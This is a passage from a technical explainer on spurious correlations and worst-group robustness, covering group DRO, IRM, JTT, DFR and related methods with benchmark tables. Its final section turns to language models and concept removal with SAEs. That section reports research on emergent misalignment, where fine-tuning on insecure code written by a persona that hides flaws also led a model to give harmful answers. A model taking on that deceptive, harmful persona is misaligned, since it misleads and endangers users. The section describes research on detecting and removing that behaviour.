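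In the colour story, where colour is the invariant feature, the last two columns would be identical because the pooled examples are the same, so Group DRO would select shape again, this time wrongly. It relies on a person to decide which feature to distrust, and here that person chose colour. IRM could in principle find the right feature in both stories, because the environment labels differ between them.

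### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test this approach. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

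A model that used only the background would be 95% accurate on these 4,795 images and wrong on all 240 exceptions. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water.

Group DRO did not work reliably with standard training. A ResNet-50 can memorise all the training images, including the 56 water birds on land. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is also close to zero for the worst group, so group DRO has nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

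The solution was *regularisation*, which here means preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was then 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% with ERM. When a network cannot fit every training example, the ones it fails to fit under ERM are the rare ones.

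They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because a network is more likely to memorise a small group without learning to recognise new examples of it. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

For the final comparison, the strength of the weight penalty, the length of training and the size of the adjustment were all tuned. The comparison also included a simpler method that samples every group equally often. The third dataset was MNLI, where the spurious feature was the presence of negation words such as "never". The figures are worst-group accuracies, with average accuracies in brackets.

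| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Most of the gain on the two image datasets came from balancing the groups, and group DRO added a few points. On MNLI, only group DRO helped. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

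The researchers chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which also need group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has many more of the rare combinations than a random sample of the training data would. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier without such a set.

### The last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network to avoid relying on the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether this is necessary. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

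| Training images | Test on normal backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background for 50% of birds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Usual background for 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Usual background for 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it did very badly on such pictures. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. It had learned the core feature, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

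The network in the last row saw no backgrounds during training on the bird task, yet it was only 75.2% accurate on images that included them. Learning to recognise the bird is therefore not enough to make a network ignore the background, and a low worst-group accuracy does not prove that the network learned the correlation from this dataset.

The last layer of such a network computes each class score as a weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ of the features zᵢ from the earlier layers. Suppose, as a simplification, that one feature is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the weights for "water bird" are 1 and 2, a water bird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a land bird. With weights of 3 and 0, the same features give a score of 3, and the network calls it a water bird.

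*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps all the earlier layers of a network trained with ERM and fits a new last layer, by ordinary logistic regression, on a small set in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard tests. It also made large ImageNet networks rely less on background and texture after minutes of training on a single graphics processor. The small set should consist of images that the network has not trained on. Reusing training images worked less well, perhaps because the network has already memorised the rare ones, so fitting them barely changes the weights.

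### Whether the network lacks the core feature

These findings weaken the claim that networks need special training to learn high-level features. On Waterbirds, the network had learned to recognise the bird, which is a high-level feature in the sense of being abstract, without any penalty. Mummadi and colleagues also found evidence against the claim when they retrained only a network's normalisation layers and it then used shape more. If the problem is how the network weights its features, a method such as PAR that changes the early layers may do more than necessary, and may remove information that a better last layer could have used.

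However, the Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, and may have learned the core feature there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on "Dominoes" images. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, which always matches the label but is harder to recognize.

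When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, logistic regression on the network's features recovered the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the top half always matched, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression on their features still recovered the digits and clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. A network can therefore fail to learn a core feature properly if the spurious feature is perfectly predictive and much simpler. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers constructed other such cases.

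DFR needs fewer group labels than group DRO, but someone still has to identify the spurious feature, such as the background, to collect a dataset in which that feature doesn't predict the label.

### Worst-group results in 2025

Newer methods also act on the features that reach the last layer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, calculate the average feature vector of each group. The difference between water birds on land and water birds on water gives a *spurious direction*, and the difference between land birds and water birds on the same background gives a *core direction*. Their method, SCER, adds two terms to the worst-group loss:

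loss = worst-group loss + λ₁ · S − λ₂ · C.

S is large when the last layer's weights point along the spurious direction and the groups lie far apart in that direction. C is the same quantity for the core direction. Training reduces S and increases C. Unlike DFR, SCER also changes the earlier layers.

Park and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, some of which they took from other papers. LISA mixes examples from different groups, PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds data, and ElRep penalises the size of the final features.

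| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% |

On Waterbirds, these results are not good evidence of progress since 2019. SCER scores 12.6 points higher than group DRO, but that group DRO figure comes from a 2023 benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for the same method in 2019, and the two group DRO figures differ by as much as SCER's apparent improvement. ERM's result on CelebA also rose, from 47.8% in the 2019 paper to 62.6% here. Differences in tuning are a likely reason for both gaps. On CelebA, the best newer methods are about 2.5 points ahead of group DRO's 2019 result.

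### When the spurious feature has no label

All these methods depend on labels that reveal the spurious feature. Suppose the annotators of Waterbirds had recorded which way each bird faces instead of its background. If direction is unrelated to background, about 95% of the birds in each of the four groups defined by class and direction have their usual background, so a model that uses only the background is about 95% accurate in every group. Group DRO would not discourage the model from using the background, because no group would have especially low accuracy. DFR would also fail, because most water birds would still appear on water in a set balanced by class and direction.

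Labels for an attribute related to the spurious feature can help when the feature itself isn't labelled. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without gender labels, using instead "wearing lipstick" and four attributes unrelated to the problem, such as eyeglasses. They formed 64 groups from every combination of these attributes and hair colour. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% with ERM. Lipstick probably worked because it is closely related to gender in these photographs. The result doesn't show that the approach would work for a spurious feature unrelated to every recorded attribute. Methods that infer the groups need some other source of information about such a feature.

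Even correct group labels leave out differences within a group. The label "water bird on land" does not record whether the land is bamboo or broadleaf forest. If most of the group's 56 training examples showed bamboo, a network could learn to recognise water birds in bamboo, reach a low loss on the group, and still fail in a broadleaf forest.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend group DRO to cover such differences. Their method minimises the loss of the worst group after an imagined adversary has also shifted the examples within each group. The adversary may move an example's feature vector by up to

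ε_g = ε / √n_g,

where ε sets the overall strength. The limit for the 56 water birds on land is therefore about eight times the limit for the 3,498 land birds on land. This reflects how little a small sample reveals about the rest of its group.

Jo and colleagues tested the method by re-splitting standard datasets so that the rare groups differed between the training and test images. They report that existing methods consistently failed on these splits, while theirs remained accurate. Their adversary can move examples in any direction in the network's feature space, so nobody has to label bamboo. However, the method still needs group labels to identify which examples are rare.

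## Methods that guess the spurious feature

Group DRO and DFR need labels for the spurious feature, and IRM needs recorded environments. Many datasets have neither, so some researchers train an ordinary network first, treat whatever features it relies on as spurious, and then train a second network that can't succeed by relying on the same features. This works only if ordinary training picks up the spurious feature before the core one. Simplicity bias is the main reason to expect this.

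### Networks that ignore complex features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this bias on artificial data in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

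One of their datasets has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature is simple, and a single threshold on it separates the two classes. The other 49 are more complex, with values that fall into five bands alternating between the classes. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect on its answers. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

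The same thing happened with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In the invented tortoise photographs, ERM relied on the background because it made fewer mistakes than the shape. Shah and colleagues found that networks may rely on a simple feature even if it makes more mistakes than a complex one. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and many seven-band features were right 100% of the time. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and were about 95% accurate on test data, even after a search over four training settings. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong instead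 of learning the better features.

Neither ensembles of networks nor adversarial training solved the problem on these datasets. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier experiments used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

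The shuffling test measures what a network's answers depend on. A network may also compute features that don't affect its answers, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they fitted new last layers.

Shah and colleagues also propose that spurious features are simple, which would explain why changing the background can harm performance so much. They point out that methods for learning higher-level features have needed domain knowledge to decide what to penalise. If spurious features were always simple, a method could penalise simple features without that knowledge. But their experiments test only whether networks prefer simple features, and the proposal has likely exceptions. In the CelebA task, for example, the core feature, blond hair, is probably simpler to detect than the spurious one, gender.

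### Three ways to use a first model's mistakes

If the first network relies on the background, its mistakes should mostly be pictures with an unusual background. The simplest method that uses them is JTT, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early so that it can't memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
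3. Train a second network on the same data, with every example in the error set repeated λ times.

We can work out the effect on the pooled digits from how often shape and colour match the label. Colour matches in 85% of the examples, and ERM follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so the error set is the 15% of examples whose colour doesn't match. With λ = 5.67, these examples have as much total weight as the rest. Colour then matches the label in half of the weighted data and doesn't help predict it, while shape still matches in 75%, so the second network has to use shape. With λ = 20, colour would match in only 22% of the weighted data, and the network could do well by predicting the opposite of the label that colour suggests.

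*Learning from failure* (LfF), a method from 2020 that Liu and colleagues also tested, trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased. If p is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q, for some q between 0 and 1.

The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the usual one. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 counts 90% as much as usual, and one with p = 0.04 counts 20% as much. The network therefore concentrates on examples that it already finds easy. The second network uses the usual loss, but multiplies the loss of each example by

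W = log p_B / (log p_B + log p_D),

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the biased network and the second network give to the correct label. If these are 10% and 50%, the weight is 0.77. If they are 95% and 70%, it is 0.13.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the first model to invent environments. Their method, EIIL, also has three steps:

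1. Train a reference model Φ with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to each of two environments e. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

The penalty in the second step is the size of the gradient

∇_w (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · loss(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ), taken at w = 1.

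Making the reference model more confident lowers the loss on examples it gets right and raises the loss on those it gets wrong. The gradients are therefore largest when one environment contains all the examples it gets right and the other all those it gets wrong. If the reference model uses only colour, this split separates the digits whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. Only shape then matches the label at the same rate in both environments, so IRM will favour it.

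Creager and colleagues prove that this is the most revealing division when the reference model uses only the spurious feature. They acknowledge that finding the division requires knowing the spurious feature or having a model that extracts it. On Colored MNIST, ERM provides such a model. On Waterbirds, the ERM model uses both the bird and the background, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but EIIL still improved worst-group accuracy by 18% compared with ERM.

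### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with other methods on four datasets. One of them, CivilComments, contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. The table shows worst-group accuracies, with average accuracies in brackets.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
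| LfF | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, although its error set on Waterbirds did not isolate the spurious feature. The set included 87.5% of the water birds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. Another 27% were land birds on water, and more than half were water birds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because water birds are rare in the training data.

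When the researchers removed those images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing the two classes. On CivilComments, balancing the labels alone worked about as well as group DRO. On MNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, and JTT's gain over ERM was the smallest of the four datasets.

JTT also needs the mistakes to come from a biased model. In a variant that updated the error set from the second network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% with updates every 50. Liu and colleagues do not establish why. Perhaps a network that has stopped using the background no longer makes the mistakes that reveal it.

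### Reversing shape and colour

On Colored MNIST, treating the first feature that ERM picks as spurious is correct. Lin and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong, using a dataset they built in which colour is the core feature and shape is misleading in the test data. Judging whether a banana is ripe is similar, since ripeness depends on colour rather than shape.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, reversed dataset |
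|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with only the core feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets because their pooled training data have the same statistics. LfF relied mostly on colour in both, so its 74.2% on the reversed dataset isn't evidence that it identified the core feature. Across the two datasets, ERM, EIIL and LfF each averaged below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM, which had the true environments, averaged about 76%.

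JTT was not part of this test, but the calculation with λ = 5.67 uses only the pooled examples, so JTT would favour shape in the colour story too. The test shows that EIIL and JTT need the spurious feature to be the one that ERM prefers, as Theorem 1 would lead us to expect, but it doesn't show that either method is useless.

The DomainBed comparison showed that IRM's result on Colored MNIST can depend on how researchers choose its settings. Still, IRM was the only one of the four general methods to succeed in both directions.

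### Environments from time or place

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, divides the data with an extra variable z instead of a first model's mistakes. Their CelebA test used annotations as z, but z can also be the date of a measurement or the latitude and longitude of a satellite image, which are often cheap to obtain. A function ρ turns z into the probabilities that an example belongs to each of K environments. The method then considers

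R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ].

Φ extracts features from the input, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss, and Rₖ is the same average with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to environment k. The bracketed term measures how much better the separate classifier does than the shared one. If the features have the same relation to the label in every environment, the separate classifiers have no advantage and the penalty is zero.

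Training adjusts Φ and ω to minimize the whole expression, while adjusting ρ and the separate classifiers to maximize it.

Suppose the dates on the digits in the shape story reveal their environment. With loss measured in bits, a model that uses shape and colour has an average loss of 0.511 and a penalty of 0.012 before multiplication by λ. A model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.811 and no penalty. The shape-only model has the lower total if λ is above about 24.

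EIIL also searches for the worst division of the data, but it can use each example's label, so it can make whichever feature the reference model relies on look unstable. In ZIN, ρ takes only z as input, which here is the date. The date doesn't indicate whether a particular digit's colour matches its label, so ρ can't separate the matches from the exceptions. If colour were the stable feature and shape the spurious one, shape's relationship to the label would vary with the date, and ZIN would keep colour. ZIN therefore uses the choice of z to identify the spurious feature, whereas EIIL infers it from the feature ERM relies on.

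### Labels in the validation set

JTT and LfF don't use group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used those labels to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first training run. They also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracies.

| | Waterbirds, settings chosen by average accuracy | Waterbirds, by worst-group accuracy | CelebA, by average accuracy | CelebA, by worst-group accuracy |
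|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels in the validation set, both methods did worse than ERM with those labels, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy usually led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

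JTT can work well with few labels. It reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling so few images is much less work than labelling the whole training set. However, someone has to know that the background is the problem before labelling even 119 images, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may be difficult in real applications.

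### Sorting examples into a tree

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, try to avoid using group labels in tuning as well. Their *neural classification tree* (NCT) starts with one output per class and trains for one to three passes through the data. Training examples that the network gets right then go to an "easy" branch of their class, and the rest go to a "hard" branch. Each branch gets its own output, and the network trains again. This process can repeat once more. To classify a new picture, the network picks the branch with the highest score and outputs that branch's class.

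The hard branches are useful only if the early mistakes are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and let ε be the share in which the first model's answer departs from the spurious feature. The share of exceptions among the mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ].

With ρ = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 72% of the mistakes. But with ε = 0.1, they make up only 32%, so the sorting depends on the first model following the spurious feature very closely. Exceptions made up about 46% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds.

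The final trees sorted the groups fairly well. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82.2% of the land birds on water and 74.4% of the water birds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair received 73.3% of the blond men. Garg and colleagues compare worst-group accuracies, many of them from earlier papers. Both GEORGE and ExMap guess the groups by clustering. GEORGE clusters a network's internal features, and ExMap clusters maps of the image areas that influenced the network's answers.

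| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| JTT | Validation images | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Validation images | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| DFR | Validation images | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These results suggest that methods can now find the groups in standard benchmarks without group labels. On Waterbirds, though, some information about the background remains in the validation images. Garg and colleagues chose their settings with a score based on the tree's own branches, but they calculated it on these images, which are balanced and so include many birds on the wrong background.

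NCT also shares JTT's assumption that the first network will find the rare examples hard to learn. In one test, Garg and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and made the digit 8 rare in training. The first network already recognised many of the 8s, so the hard branch isolated them less cleanly. NCT's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for ERM. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting fails if the rare examples are easy to learn.

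### When a person looks for the feature

People can also inspect what a network uses and decide for themselves whether it is spurious. Many tools for this produce a heatmap, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on a watermark in the corner of a photograph, but Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2022 that explanation methods often miss spurious signals that the user doesn't already know about.

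*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several reasons why this can happen. Not every image contains the spurious feature, so a person may see many heatmaps that look fine before seeing one that highlights it. Heatmaps also show only which pixels the network used, so they are little help when two features occupy the same pixels. For example, if a tissue slide has a purple tint, a heatmap that highlights the cells doesn't show whether the network used their shape or their colour.

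*Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) addresses the first problem by sorting many heatmaps at once:

1. For each image, a program starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers as "relevance". Neuron i receives the share zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ of the relevance of neuron j in the next layer, where zᵢⱼ is what i contributed to j.
2. The program groups images with similar relevance maps. It can use maps from deeper layers, where tint and shape may be easier to separate.
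3. A person looks at each group and decides whether it reflects a valid way of classifying the images or a spurious one. All images in the group get the corresponding label.

These labels can replace hand-made group labels in methods such as group DRO. The third step still takes domain knowledge, because the program can't identify which groups are the problem.

### Repairing networks with 1,000 images

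Delzer and Bender tested whether this works when data are scarce. They used five image tasks, each with one spurious feature:

- whether a small square is dark or bright (the brightness of the background);
- whether a celebrity is smiling (the opacity of an added watermark);
- whether a celebrity is blond (gender);
- whether tissue contains cancer (the tint produced by each hospital's equipment);
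- whether an ovarian follicle is growing (its size).

They made two versions of each of the first four tasks, one with the spurious feature skewed in both classes and one with it skewed in only one. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups had eight training and two validation images. The follicle task had 1,507 images, and its correlation occurred naturally. For each of the nine datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to repair it with five methods.

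Two of these were DFR and group DRO. Another two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first estimate the direction v of the spurious feature in the network's internal representation a. If q is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others, one estimate is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

calculated within one class so that v doesn't also capture the core feature. P-ClArC removes the part of every representation that lies along v. RR-ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with the penalty

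λ · (∇ₐ f(a) · v)²,

where f(a) combines the class scores into one number. The penalty is large if a small step along v would change the scores. It acts directly on the spurious feature, but only after someone has supplied q.

The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), needs no group labels. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the new image really belongs to the other class. If the network detects smiles, for example, and the change gave someone a smile, the method discards the image. If the change only made a watermark bolder, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label.

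The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups in each dataset and then over the datasets. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

| | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels, all nine datasets | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |
| True group labels, the five datasets | 63.7% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 85.0% |
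| SpRAy labels, the five datasets | 63.7% | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 85.0% |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC was second overall. Neither helped on the version of the cancer task in which only one class was skewed. DFR did best on that version. Replacing the true labels with SpRAy's lowered the average score of every method that used them.

The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, normally a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which none of the other methods received. The teacher also judged four altered images for every original, so a dataset of 1,000 images would need 4,000 judgements, whereas labelling the spurious feature by hand would take 1,000. However, a CFKD teacher needs to know only the correct class of each image and doesn't have to suspect a particular spurious feature in advance. Bender was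 also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

DFR was at a disadvantage because, on eight of the datasets, it had only 32 images for fitting the last layer, and the network had already trained on them. The small validation sets also made every comparison less reliable. Most methods' settings were chosen using accuracy measured on these sets, where a group with two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. This may explain why some methods occasionally did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

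SpRAy failed on both versions of the hair-colour task, where the spurious feature was gender. A network can infer gender from many parts of a face, such as the eyebrows, the chin or a beard, so the relevance maps don't form clear groups. Even where SpRAy succeeded, some datasets required a long search for suitable settings. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature would have found the same groups.

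## Removing named concepts when fine-tuning language models

RR-ClArC, one of the methods Delzer and Bender compared, penalises an image network for relying on a particular direction in its internal representation. Similar methods exist for language models, which turn text into vectors called *activations* and use them to predict the next piece of text. Many concepts, such as "female" or "medical", seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. If so, a method can remove a concept by removing its direction, but someone has to find the direction and decide the concept is unwanted.

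### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the part the SAE does not reproduce. Training keeps ε(x) small but also penalises the sum of the fᵢ(x), so most of them are zero for any one text. The few nonzero ones are often easy to describe in words.

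In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, the part written as ε(x), so a person who reads the features doesn't see everything the model uses.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

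Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Group DRO and JTT would not work here, because both need training examples that break this pattern, such as biographies of male nurses.

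SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect the features that contribute most and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still deleted.

The first step measures how much the loss m would change if feature i were zero. Running the model again for every feature would be slow, so a simple approximation uses the gradient:

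m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x) ≈ −fᵢ(x) · ∂m/∂fᵢ.

For example, if a feature has the value 2 and the gradient is −0.3, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.6, which means the classifier relies on it. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that evaluates the gradient at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

They found 67 influential features. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they deleted it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

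The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "matches gender" column shows how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse, which should be 50%. The worst-group column uses the same measure as the one for the bird images.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
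| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features deleted using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons deleted using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time when gender fitted the profession and 25% of the time when it didn't. After SHIFT and further training, these figures were about 95% and 91%. So the classifier had learned something about professions from data where gender predicted profession perfectly, much as the Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise the bird.

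Choosing the features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. Human judgement didn't help with neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them.

The test was favourable to SHIFT in some ways. A person can read 67 features, but a larger model may use far more, and gender is easier to recognise than many other spurious features. Later work has extended the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs specialised in rare concepts raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by another 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran SHIFT on three language models and compared it with CircuitLasso, a faster way of finding the influential features. CircuitLasso reached similar accuracy with fewer features, so a person has less to read.

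### Projecting a concept out during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the spurious feature. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks a concept during fine-tuning.

One use of concept removal is to prevent *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a spurious correlation. Every training example combines the task of writing flawed code with the persona of someone who hides the flaws on purpose, so the model learns both. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material, the broader misalignment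 did not appear.

CAFT gets candidate directions from an SAE or from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A person or another language model looks at texts that score high on each direction and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the program removes these directions from every activation h in the chosen layers:

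h′ = h − V Vᵀ h.

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to be removed. With a single direction v, the projection is h′ = h − (h · v)v. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. The gradient passes through the same projection during backpropagation, so training can't lower the loss by changing h along the removed directions. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

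Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the insecure code. The desired task is writing flawed code, which the model did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Flawed code on request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
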